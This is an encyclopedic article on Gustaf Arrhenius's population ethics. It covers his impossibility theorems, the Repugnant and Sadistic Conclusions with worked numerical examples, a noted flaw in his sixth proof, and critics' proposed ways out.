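# Gustaf Arrhenius on population ethics and obligations to future generations

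## Arrhenius's work and the problem of comparing populations

Gustaf Arrhenius (born 1966) is a Swedish philosopher who works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares futures that differ in who exists and how many people exist. He is best known for his impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of such futures can meet a short list of requirements that nearly everyone accepts. He also writes on democratic theory, especially on who should have a say in a decision.

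In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) thanks Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose lectures in Uppsala drew him to philosophy from a medical degree that bored him. He earned two doctorates, which Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* dates to 1999 (Toronto) and 2000 (Uppsala). *Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory* is his Uppsala thesis, and he had already defended an earlier version of part of it in Toronto. He later became professor of practical philosophy (roughly, ethics and related fields) at Stockholm University, and gave his inaugural lecture in September 2012.

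The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS, 2014) announced that Arrhenius, then a fellow there, would take over the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm on 1 November 2014. The Institute's research ranges from hiring discrimination to AI. Its directors usually leave after about six years, but the board extended his term until 2026, according to the Institute's *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018). He was still in charge in May 2026, when the Institute's *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes* (2026) gave his title as CEO. It is less certain that he still is at the end of the year, because the only evidence is weak. None of the ten items in the Institute's *News* from 25 May to 19 November 2026 is about a successor.

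### The thesis, the book and the handbook

By 2000 philosophers had spent about thirty years looking for a theory that fits our intuitions about duties to future generations. Arrhenius's thesis examines the candidates, from classical utilitarianism to theories that give weight to equality or to what people deserve. He also collects conditions that any acceptable theory should meet and proves that no theory meets them all.

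A book was supposed to follow the thesis. Arrhenius's (2009) manuscript, *Population ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations*, has a subtitle close to the thesis title and also centres on the theorems. Academia Europaea's list of his publications, last updated in October 2013, gives it as forthcoming from Oxford University Press in 2014. Arrhenius (2017) briefly summarised "my book" in *Précis Population Ethics*, but the book does not appear to have been published.

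Arrhenius edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) with Krister Bykvist, Tim Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. Part one covers the field's paradoxes and possible ways out of them, and part two examines the assumptions behind the paradoxes. The last part turns to practical questions. In it, Sarah Conly argues that states may sometimes take steps to stop people having many children, and Julia Mosquera writes on disability. In an Institute for Futures Studies interview about the book, also titled *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, Arrhenius warns readers not to expect a single message from it. He also recalls that when he was writing his thesis, many people associated the subject with China's one-child policy. He answers that whether a larger population would be better is a very different question from what a state may do to bring it about.

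### Choices that decide who will exist

Until the 1970s, Arrhenius says in the same interview, theories of justice were about how to divide a cake among a given group of people. But large social decisions also affect how many people will exist, and which people. An energy policy or a tax reform affects where people live and work, and therefore who meets whom and who has children together. After enough generations, the people alive will be different individuals from those who would have lived if another option had been chosen.

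This ruins the most natural test of a bad policy, which is to look for the people it made worse off. Suppose we waste the earth's resources, and everyone alive in three hundred years has a life barely worth living. Had we been careful, just as many people would have had wonderful lives. The people in the poor future are not worse off because of our waste, since their lives are worth living and they would never have existed under the careful policy. The people who would have lived in the rich future are not worse off either, because they never exist. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do what they like as long as they harm nobody else, so it seems to permit the waste. Arrhenius thinks this is plainly the wrong answer, and most people would agree.

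Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The standard treatment is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some philosophers still try to defend the idea that harm is involved. Finneron-Burns notes in the interview that people in the field disagree about whether bringing someone into existence with a good life benefits them, harms them because parts of it are bad, or does neither. She adds that, unless someone finds a flaw in the argument, people born into a hotter world could not complain that we did nothing about the climate, because without our inaction they would not exist.

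The obvious alternative is to compare the two futures as wholes instead of looking for victims. The future with the wonderful lives is better, and we should have picked it. The comparison is easy here because both futures contain the same number of people. When the numbers differ, it is not obvious how to compare the futures.

### Welfare levels and population axiologies

A person's welfare level is how good her whole life is for her. A neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it, has a welfare level of zero. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are worse than neutral. Arrhenius distinguishes welfare from other kinds of value that a life can have. A dramatic, beautiful or morally upright life can still go badly for the person living it.

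Arrhenius deliberately leaves open whether welfare consists of pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, or some mixture. His general results hold on any of these accounts, so nobody can avoid them by switching to a different theory of the good life. He measures whole lives partly because it can be hard to say when a benefit occurs, for example if finishing your life's work makes your life better.

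A population axiology ranks possible populations by how good they are, where the number of people, who they are and how well they live may all differ. Such a ranking does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do, although it is hard to see how to settle that question without some view on which futures are better.

The thesis also uses the contributive value of a life as a useful way to tell axiologies apart. A life's contributive value is the value of a population that includes that person minus the value of the same population without her. The three best-known views imply different contributive values for the same life.

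The total view, which classical utilitarians hold, is that the best population is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Each life adds its own welfare to the sum regardless of who else exists, so a life at welfare level 30 adds 30.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have developed the critical-level view, which sets a welfare threshold above zero. A life's contribution to a population's value is its welfare minus this threshold. If the threshold is 20, a life at 30 adds 10, and a life at 10 subtracts 10, even though it is worth living.

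The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, so the value of adding a person depends on how well off everyone else is. If *n* people have an average welfare of *a*, adding one more person at level *w* changes the average by (*w* − *a*)/(*n* + 1), which is positive whenever *w* is greater than *a*. This has the odd result that adding someone at −90 to a world where everyone is at −100 counts as an improvement.

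It is tempting to say that the last two views are just confused, because a life that is good for the person living it must surely make the world better. Arrhenius replies that this mixes up a theory of what makes lives good with a theory of what makes populations good. The link between the two is something to argue for, and the way to argue is to look at cases. Here are five, with the critical level at 20:

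| Population | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 1,001 people at 1 | 1,001 | 1 | −19,019 |
| 10 people at 100, plus 1 at −100 | 900 | about 82 | 680 |
| 10 people at 100, plus 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 | 1,100 |
| 10 people at 100, plus 100 at 10 | 2,000 | about 18 | −200 |

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In the top two rows, ten people with excellent lives add up to 1,000 and 1,001 people with lives barely worth living add up to 1,001, so the larger population is better on the total view. If the ten people were better off, at 1,000 each, a population of 10,001 people at level 1 would still be better. Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the general claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

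Arrhenius illustrates the problem with a choice between about one billion people per generation with very good, long lives and ten billion whose lives are short, hard and only just worth living. He says that most people prefer the first, while classical utilitarianism can rank the second higher. The larger population has more total welfare only if each of its lives contains more than a tenth of the welfare of a very good life. If the levels are 1 and 100, a utilitarian would choose the one billion. The example is therefore milder than it looks. The stronger objection to the total view is that enough additional people can make up for any loss of quality.

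The other two views give the right answer in this case. The average view scores the ten people at 100 and the crowd at 1, and the critical-level view counts each member of the crowd as a loss of 19. But the critical-level view faces a milder version of the problem. A population of 801 people at level 21 scores 801, which is more than the 800 for the ten excellent lives. How bad that is depends on how good a life at 21 is. A defender who finds such a life too poor can raise the critical level, but that has a drawback, as the next problem shows.

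### The Sadistic Conclusion

In another case, there are again ten people at 100, and more people will exist whatever we do. We can add either one person at −100, whose life is terrible, or ten people at 50, whose lives are good. On the average view, adding the terrible life is better, because it lowers the average to about 82, while adding the ten good lives lowers it to 75.

Arrhenius gave the name Sadistic Conclusion to the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. Neither view implies that adding a tormented person is good in itself. In this example both additions make the population worse, but on the average view the good lives make it worse by more. That ranking holds even if the good lives are improved, as long as they stay below about level 82. Adding 101 people at level 80 would still lower the average more than adding one person at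 −100.

The critical-level view reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Lives between zero and the critical level are worth living, but adding one lowers the total value by the amount it falls short of that level. If the critical level is 20, adding one person at −100 lowers the total by 120, while adding a hundred people at 10 lowers it by 1,000. The view therefore implies that adding the terrible life is better. Even thirteen people at 10 would be worse than the one at −100.

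Suppose the defender has raised the bar to 60 to avoid the problem of the crowd at 21. A life at 50 then counts as a loss of 10, and the person at −100 as a loss of 160, so adding seventeen people with lives at 50 is worse than adding the one terrible life. Lowering the bar shrinks the range of good lives that count as losses, but the problem disappears only when the bar is at zero, which makes the critical-level view the same as the total view. The total view never ranks adding the bad lives above adding the good ones, since good lives always raise the sum and bad ones always lower it, but it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

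### Where the trouble comes from

The opening pages of Arrhenius's thesis suggest that the problem isn't limited to these three theories. He describes three futures without giving figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In the B-future, ten people live at a welfare level of 100. The C-future adds a thousand people at level 1 to those same ten. In the A-future, there are 1,010 people, all at level 3.

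Most people think that B is better than A. C does not seem worse than B, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and it would be strange to say that it would be better if they had never existed. And A does not seem worse than C. In A, the worst off gain 2,000 between them compared with C and the best off lose 970, the total and the average are both higher, and everyone is equal. But if A is no worse than C, and C is no worse than B, then A is no worse than B, which contradicts the first judgement.

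Each of the three views avoids the contradiction by rejecting one of these beliefs. On the total view, A is better than B after all. On the average view and the critical-level view (with the critical level at 20), the thousand extra people make C worse than B. The argument is a simplified version of what Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox, and Parfit also rejected the claim that C is no worse than B.

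Arrhenius doesn't try to show in the thesis that the world faces such a choice, and he is rather scornful of philosophers who make vague claims about practical relevance. He is worried about moral justification. We test moral theories against the convictions that we still hold after careful thought, so if those convictions contradict each other, every theory will fail the test. The paradox doesn't yet show that they do. He calls it "hopelessly vague" as it stands, and he thinks critics have had pretty good grounds for attacking at least two of its three judgements. So he set out to replace them with exact conditions that demand as little as possible, which makes them harder to reject.

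## The sixth impossibility theorem, step by step

Arrhenius has proved six theorems about conditions of this kind. The sixth is his favourite, but it is hard to follow, so it helps to begin with the second. Teruji Thomas reduces the proof of the second to three lines in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems* (2016). With numbers filled in, the proof starts with ten people living at level 100.

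1. Raise the ten to 101 and add 990 people at level 1. This makes things no worse, by Dominance Addition: adding people with lives worth living, while also making everyone who was already there better off, never makes a population worse.
2. Level everyone to 2. The total stays at 2,000 and the inequality disappears. This is no worse either, by Inequality Aversion: however many people are at the top, there is some number at the bottom large enough that putting everyone on one level in between would be at least as good.
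3. Raise all 1,000 people to 3. This is better, by Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then it is the better population.

So 1,000 lives at level 3 are better than ten at 100. The same steps work for any number of people at any high level, which gives us the Repugnant Conclusion.

Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of people at the bottom is large enough. The example uses 990 only to keep the total at 2,000 during the levelling. If you care much more about the people at the top, the argument still works with a million people at level 1 instead. To block it at this step, you would have to hold that no number of people at the bottom could ever justify the levelling.

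### Why Arrhenius went further

Dominance Addition can be disputed. Arrhenius (1999) pointed out in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that the earlier paradoxes all relied on some version of the Mere Addition Principle, on which adding lives worth living never makes a population worse. Dominance Addition is milder because the existing people also gain. But Arrhenius (2022) grants in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that some philosophers have quite good reasons to reject mere addition. For example, the added people may make an equal population very unequal, and the gains to the existing people may not outweigh that.

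The other problem is that some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and see the three-line proof as a good argument for it. So Arrhenius looked for a worse conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living is better than the excellent population.

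The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1,000. A thousand people at −100 have a total of −100,000, but adding 101,001 people at level 1 raises the total to 1,001. On the total view, the world with a thousand tormented people is therefore better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, notes that someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one.

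By Thomas's count, Arrhenius's first four impossibility theorems come from his thesis. The third and fourth don't use Dominance Addition, but they lead only to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The fifth, from 2003, leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion but needs Dominance Addition again. The sixth, which he published in 2009 and revised in 2011, is meant to lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion without Dominance Addition.

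### The five conditions

The 2011 theorem is that no population axiology satisfies all of these:

- *Egalitarian Dominance*, as above.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* Make any one person slightly worse off, however well or badly off she is to begin with. Lifting enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for it.
- *Non-Elitism.* Make one of the best-off people slightly worse off. Raising enough of the worst off to her new level makes up for it.
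- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of terrible lives such that adding people with lives worth living, however many, is always at least as good as adding those terrible lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* Whatever population already exists, there are some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

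Apart from Egalitarian Dominance, each condition requires only that some number be large enough, and that number could be a quadrillion. Weak Non-Sadism is much weaker than a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. It allows that adding one tormented person might be better than adding a hundred people with mediocre lives, as long as this stops being true at some amount of torment. Weak Quality Addition rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion and is slightly stronger than a ban on it, because it applies no matter who else exists.

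### The proof

The proof compares four populations in a cycle. The numbers are only illustrative. The last three columns give each population's value on the total view, the average view and the critical-level view (with a critical level of 20).

| Population | Lives | Total | Average | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,970 at 2 and 1,030 at 1 | 6,970 | about 1.7 | −73,030 |
| 2 | 30 at 100 and 10 at −100 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,200 |
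| 3 | 10 at 100 and 30 at 3 | 1,090 | about 27 | 290 |
| 4 | 4,000 at 3 | 12,000 | 3 | −68,000 |

The five conditions imply that each population is at least as good as the one below it, and also that the bottom one is better than the top one, so no ranking can satisfy all five.

Non-Elitism and Weak Non-Sadism together imply that population 1 is at least as good as population 2. Both can be compared with a crowd of 4,000 in which 30 people are at level 100 and the other 3,970 are at level 1. Lowering the 30 to level 2 and raising 2,940 of the others to level 2 gives population 1, which is at least as good as the original crowd by many applications of Non-Elitism. Replacing the original crowd's 3,970 people at level 1 with ten people at level −100 gives population 2, and by Weak Non-Sadism the original crowd is at least as good as population 2.

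Populations 2 and 3 each have 40 people, ten of whom are at level 100 in both. The other 30 are all at level 3 in population 3. In population 2, twenty of them are at 100 and ten are at −100. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority implies that if enough people go from 3 to 100, their gains make up for ten others going from 3 to −100. Population 2 is therefore at least as good as population 3.

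Populations 3 and 4 have 30 people at level 3 in common. Population 3 adds some excellent lives to them, and population 4 adds 3,970 more lives at level 3. Two changes turn population 3 into population 4. The first replaces some of the excellent lives with terrible lives and a very large number of lives at level 3, which is no improvement by Weak Quality Addition. The second raises the terrible lives to level 3 and lowers the remaining excellent lives to level 3, which is no improvement by General Non-Extreme Priority. Population 3 is therefore at least as good as population 4.

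Finally, populations 4 and 1 both have 4,000 people. Everyone in population 4 is better off than anyone in population 1, so population 4 is better by Egalitarian Dominance, which makes the ranking circular.

Every theory has to break the circle somewhere, and the table shows where the three standard views do. The total falls from population 1 to population 3, as it should, and then jumps to 12,000, so the total view violates Weak Quality Addition. On the other two views, the jump comes between populations 1 and 2. Both violate Weak Non-Sadism because they rank adding ten people in torment above adding 3,970 people whose lives are barely worth living. Making the torment worse or more widespread doesn't prevent the violation, because adding more people at level 1 restores the ranking.

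### The assumption of small steps

Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority concern slight losses, while the proof needs people to fall from 100 to 2 or from 3 to −100. Arrhenius builds these large changes from many small ones, and the number of people involved can grow very fast. Suppose that one worse-off person's gain is always enough to make up for one better-off person's slight loss. A person at 100 and a person at 1 can then both move to 99. Add two more people from level 1, and all four can move to 98. Continuing down to level 2 takes 2<sup>98</sup> people, or about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>, for each excellent life at the start. (The table uses far fewer people because its population sizes are chosen to keep total welfare constant.) The size of this number doesn't affect the theorem, which only needs it to be finite.

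But the number of steps does have to be finite. Arrhenius assumes that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two. He thinks this is probably true, because he doubts that differences in welfare can be infinitely fine. If he is wrong, he says, we can run the proof on a selection of levels that is as fine-grained as we like. His 2022 chapter assumes only that you can get from any level to any other in a finite number of slight changes, such as adding a minor pain or shortening a life by a minute or two. Thomas suggests steps the size of the welfare you get from a gram of chocolate. The steps have to be this small for the conditions to be convincing, because it is much less obvious that gains to the worst off could always make up for one person's loss if that loss is huge.

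Otherwise the theorem requires only that we can say whether one person is better off than another, not by how much. Arrhenius contrasts this with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking, where the usual remedy is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius's theorem already allows those comparisons, and even perfect measurements of everyone's welfare would not remove the contradiction.

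### A mistake in the published proof

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem. He does not say exactly which line is wrong, but in the 2011 paper it appears to be step 12 of Lemma 1.3, which is part of the move from population 3 to population 4.

Weak Quality Addition allows the numbers of excellent and terrible lives to depend on who else exists. In the lemma, Arrhenius chooses numbers that work for a background population X. He then works out how many further excellent lives it takes to make up for the terrible ones. In step 12 he applies Weak Quality Addition with those further lives already present, so the background is no longer X, and nothing guarantees that the old numbers still work. Choosing new numbers doesn't help, because they may bring in more terrible lives, and the excellent lives needed to make up for those change the background again.

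The loop stops if the same set of terrible lives must work for every background. This condition is slightly stronger than Weak Quality Addition, so the surviving theorem is slightly weaker. As Thomas puts it, the other four conditions still imply that, for any number of terrible lives, there is some background population to which adding those lives and enough lives at level 3 is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. Arrhenius had claimed that a single background would work for every number of terrible lives. Thomas considers his own version not much less repugnant than Arrhenius's, though he admits that the difference is hard to understand.

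The error seems to matter little, because the fourth theorem uses the same four conditions and doesn't depend on the faulty step. Anyone who accepts those conditions still has to accept that adding many lives barely worth living can be better than adding excellent ones. Arrhenius does not seem to have published a corrected proof, and his 2022 chapter cites the 2011 proof without mentioning a problem.

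### Can any moral theory be justified?

Arrhenius concludes from the theorem that if the conditions express our considered moral beliefs, at least one of those beliefs is false. A justified theory presumably has to be consistent, so we seem forced to conclude that "there is no moral theory which can be justified". In the manuscript of his book, he explains why the doubt might spread beyond population ethics. We have examined these beliefs about as carefully as we can examine any moral belief, so if they can still mislead us, our other moral beliefs might too.

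Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, points out that Arrhenius raises this as a threat to overcome and does not endorse it. Moberger then tries to remove the threat by contrasting two cases. If we discovered that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, we would stop trusting our sense of arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though these beliefs cannot all be true. We don't conclude that we are bad at spotting losing tickets, because we already knew that our reasons for each belief were not conclusive.

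Moberger thinks Arrhenius's conditions are more like the lottery tickets. They are sweeping principles about all possible populations, and one of them could be nearly true but fail in some odd case, as Newton's mechanics does. Some are also less convincing than others. Utilitarians who hold the total view already reject the condition that rules out repugnant additions, and the remaining conditions give the rest of us an argument for rejecting it too. He adds that the sceptic's reasoning would undermine most of philosophy. For example, it seems that we cannot have free will whether our actions are determined or a matter of chance, and that without free will nobody is responsible for anything. Yet we hold murderers responsible, and philosophers treat the conflict as a puzzle to work on.

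This is a good answer to general moral scepticism. A contradiction among principles about populations of any possible size is a poor reason to doubt that torturing people for fun is wrong. The answer helps less with population ethics itself, because Moberger doesn't settle which condition to give up. He also takes the third theorem as his main example, and the condition he doubts there only rules out a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. In the sixth theorem, rejecting the corresponding condition means accepting that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of torment.

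### Knutsson's objection

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2024) would give up General Non-Extreme Priority. In his view, making good lives better can never make up for someone else's suffering, so he rejects the step between populations 3 and 2, where ten people fall from 3 to −100 so that twenty others can rise from 3 to 100. By his account, the third to sixth theorems all rely on trades like this. He rejects the first two theorems because he doesn't think positive welfare exists.

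Arrhenius anticipated the objection in a passage of his thesis that Knutsson quotes. He calls this kind of trade "bad lives for very good lives" and says that some theorists with "a negativist inclination" might find it bothersome. This understates the problem. General Non-Extreme Priority sounds harmless because it is about one slight loss, but applying it repeatedly can justify any number of hellish lives. Knutsson is right that this is a lot to build into a condition that every reasonable theory must supposedly meet. Arrhenius has written that everyone seems to agree on his conditions, but theorists clearly disagree about this one.

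Knutsson would instead rank populations by how much suffering and other illbeing they contain, with the least being best. The best possible population then has nobody in it, and a world of ten billion wonderful lives and one headache is worse than an empty one. Knutsson accepts that an empty population is best and does not object to a theory that makes having children wrong. Most people will see these implications as reasons to look for another theory.

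One could object more weakly that nothing makes up for extreme suffering, but the small steps make even this hard to hold. The fall from 3 to −100 consists of 103 slight losses. If enough excellent lives could make up for each of them, they could make up for the whole fall. So if nothing can make up for the fall, then nothing can make up for at least one of the slight losses, not even lifting a trillion other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones. That loss might be a few more minutes of pain in a life that is already bad.

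## The proposed ways out of the theorem

Knutsson simply rejects one of the five conditions. Most other replies start from a more general idea about value that gives a reason to drop a condition or an assumption behind the proof. Some philosophers change whose welfare counts, some add other values to welfare, and some change what it means to rank outcomes. Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

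### Changing who counts

The person-affecting restriction is the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. It seems to be an easy way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If existing is never better for a person than not existing, a huge population of people with lives barely worth living isn't better for anybody.

Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, tests the person-affecting restriction on an energy policy. The policy makes the present people of a country slightly better off, but its waste will make future lives miserable. Without the policy, different people will live in the future, and their lives will be very good. The strict version of the restriction ignores people who exist in only one of the two outcomes. It therefore ranks the policy as better, because the present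 people gain slightly. A common repair is to say that a bad life is worse for a person than no life, but a good life is not better than no life. This still gives the wrong answer if the future people under the policy have lives barely worth living instead of miserable ones.

The strict version also runs in a circle. Take three groups of the same size:

| Outcome | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
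| A | 10 | 5 | do not exist |
| B | do not exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | do not exist | 10 |

Only group Y exists in both A and B, and it is better off in B, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Yet the three outcomes have the same pattern of welfare and look equally good.

These problems arise because the strict version denies that existence can be better or worse for a person than non-existence. The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known argument for this. He argues that if it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But it could not have been worse for her, because she would never have existed.

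Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that the first step is a mistake. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs, and it can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even when they don't obtain. If a woman is alive, all three exist, and her life can be better for her than her non-existence. Had she never lived, the relation could not hold without her, so nothing would have been worse for her.

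A person has no welfare level in a world where she never exists, so Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain "better for her" by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about her. One outcome is better for her than another if the angel would prefer it for her sake, and the angel would prefer a good life to no life and no life to a bad one. In 2003, Arrhenius doubted that such comparisons make sense in ordinary terms, though he suggested a similar test with a benevolent observer.

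Melinda Roberts gives non-existent people a welfare of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical because "Wellbeing presupposes being." In *On the social and personal value of existence* (2015), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that never existing can be worse for a potential person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this treats persons as abstract objects, which have no bodies and cannot be happy or sad.

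The guardian angel argument gives the right answer about energy, but the restriction no longer blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2015) shows in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* that the conclusion in fact becomes harder to avoid. The first step of the three-line proof raises ten people from 100 to 101 and adds 990 people at 1. If a life worth living is better for a person than no life, this change is better for everyone who would exist in either outcome, so it is hard to deny that it is better overall. This is a strong argument for Dominance Addition, the disputed condition behind the step. Levelling everyone's welfare then leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. A defender of the restriction can reject the levelling step, but that reply doesn't depend on the restriction.

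Philosophers still defend person-affecting views, and Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, lists Holtug, Frick and Bader as defenders. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* points out that many of the standard arguments against such views use premises that their defenders are happy to reject.

### One long life or two short ones

Suppose we can either give one person a long life worth 100, or give her a life worth 50 and then let a second person live a life worth 50. The totals are the same, but many people would choose the long life. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius (2008) examines two theories that seem to support this choice. His example compares five billion people who each live for 200 years with two successive groups of five billion who each live for 100 years.

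The first theory is the critical-level view. If the critical level is 20, the long life scores 80 and the two short lives score 30 each, or 60 together. Arrhenius thinks this gets the popular answer for the wrong reason. He suspects most people's underlying intuition is that we shouldn't make someone worse off when nobody else benefits. The critical-level view favours concentrating welfare in few people whether or not anyone loses. It would still favour the one life if the long-lived person were someone else entirely, and it ranks thousand-year lives above twice as many five-hundred-year lives. It also favours concentrating suffering. One life at −100 scores −120, and even one at −115 scores −135, while two lives at −50 score −140 together.

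The critical level also has to be very high. Suppose a couple's child will have eighty very good years if they have no more children. If they have another baby, the baby will have eighty such years and the first child only forty-one. Most people would say the couple should not have the baby. But if the critical level is the welfare of forty very good years, having the baby scores 41 (40 + 1) and not having it scores 40. A high enough critical level avoids this result, but then lives with forty very good years count as losses, and for any number of lives in torment, enough of these lives would be worse. Arrhenius considers this a decisive objection.

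On the second theory, which he calls comparativism, an outcome loses value when people in it could have fared better in another available outcome. A simple version subtracts from the total welfare what each person has lost compared with her best alternative. If the first person gets 50 when she could have had 100, the two short lives score 100 − 50 = 50, while the long life scores 100 because the second person loses nothing by not existing. This version also avoids the circle with the three groups, because one group falls 5 short in each outcome and all three outcomes score 10 (counting the figures as group totals).

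But if ten people are at level 10 in outcome A, the same ten are at 8 in B, and ten different people are at 7 in C, then B scores 80 − 20 = 60 and C scores 70, even though everyone in B is better off than anyone in C. Arrhenius grants that comparativists may be willing to accept this result, since they care about harm as well as welfare. As a way out of the sixth theorem, however, the view has a serious drawback, because it violates Egalitarian Dominance, the hardest of the five conditions to give up.

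Comparativism doesn't reliably protect long lives either. Ten people at level 10 score 100. Lowering them to 1 and adding two hundred people at 1 scores 210 − 90 = 120, where 90 is the welfare the ten lose. If harm counts more heavily, adding more newcomers still outweighs it. Giving harm absolute priority would protect the ten, but then sparing one existing person a pinprick could matter more than whether any number of future people have excellent lives or lives barely worth living.

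The disagreement about longevity continues. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer people. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, finds no fully compelling defence in the literature of the popular view that fewer, longer lives are better, and proposes a new defence that also applies to animals and to humanity as a whole.

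### Desert and equality

On the total view, it doesn't matter who gets the welfare. Fred Feldman's "justicism", introduced in *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (1995), adjusts the value of welfare according to what people deserve. If everyone deserves a decent life, a large population at welfare level 1 gets much less than it deserves, which might make it worse than a small population with excellent lives.

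In a simplified version of the idea, everyone deserves 20 and we subtract any shortfall from a person's welfare. A life at 1 then counts as −18 and a life at −100 as −220, so adding thirteen people with lives worth living is worse than adding one person in torment, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. If the people at 1 instead deserve only 1, they get what they deserve, and the Repugnant Conclusion comes back. Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, concludes that justicism is not convincing as a population axiology and that it is unclear whether it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Feldman can still reply that justicism answers a different complaint. Arrhenius explains in *Desert as Fit* that it is meant to deal with the objection that utilitarianism ignores distributive justice.

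Equality gives a better reason to reject Dominance Addition, which allows changes that can make an equal population very unequal. Person-affecting theorists will ask for whom the inequality is worse. In an example from Arrhenius's thesis, Krister and Erik are equally happy in one outcome. In another, both are happier, but Krister is happier than Erik. If the second outcome is worse in some way, it is not worse for either of them.

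It is also unclear how to measure equality when the population grows. Arrhenius and Julia Mosquera have developed "positive egalitarianism", the view that equal relations between people are good and unequal ones are bad. Adding 990 people at level 1 to ten people at level 100 creates 9,900 unequal pairs, but also 489,555 equal pairs among the newcomers. If all pairs counted equally, the addition would be a large gain for equality.

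The egalitarian objection doesn't apply to the sixth theorem, which doesn't use Dominance Addition. An egalitarian could instead reject General Non-Extreme Priority, because it lets a very badly off person be made worse off so that others can have excellent lives. But the condition requires only that some number of excellent lives make up for one person's slight loss, so rejecting it would require giving the worst off something close to absolute priority.

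### Superior goods and small steps

Perhaps some goods are superior to others, in the sense that some amount of the one outweighs any amount of the other. James Griffin suggests, for example, that fifty years at a very high level of well-being might be better than any number of years barely worth living. If the goods in excellent lives are superior in this way, the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

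The usual objection relies on a sequence of goods that runs from the finest in life to muzak and potatoes, Parfit's example of a drab existence, with each good only marginally worse than the one before. If enough of each good could match any amount of the one before it, then, step by step, enough muzak and potatoes could match any amount of the finest good. So if the finest good is superior to muzak and potatoes, some amount of one good in the sequence must outweigh any amount of the next, even though the next is almost as good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value superiority*, present this as a dilemma: either there are no superior goods, or one good can be superior to another that is only marginally worse.

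Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, answers that the objection begs the question, because someone who believes in superior goods will deny that a finite series of marginal steps connects the best goods to the worst. The sixth theorem relies on the same assumption, since its proof turns excellent lives into poor ones through many slight losses.

Carlson constructs a theory of welfare in which the assumption fails. Two numbers describe each life, the first for higher goods and the second for lesser goods. Lives are compared by the first number, and the second only breaks ties. An excellent life might be (1, 0), a life barely worth living (0, 1) and a terrible life (−1, 0). A slight change affects only the second number. The best population has the largest total of first numbers, and the total of second numbers again breaks ties.

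This theory satisfies all five conditions of the sixth theorem. Weak Quality Addition holds because adding excellent lives raises the first total, adding terrible lives lowers it, and adding any number of lives at (0, 1) leaves it unchanged. General Non-Extreme Priority also holds, but no series of slight losses leads from (0, 3) to (−1, 0), so the proof can't use the condition to lower anyone to a terrible life. Carlson shows that the theory also satisfies the conditions of the first, fourth and fifth theorems. Thomas independently described a very similar theory.

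The second and third theorems still hold, because they use Inequality Aversion, which the theory violates. Carlson finds that condition contestable. It implies that giving one extra second of mild pleasure to enough people is at least as good as raising a great many of them to the best life imaginable.

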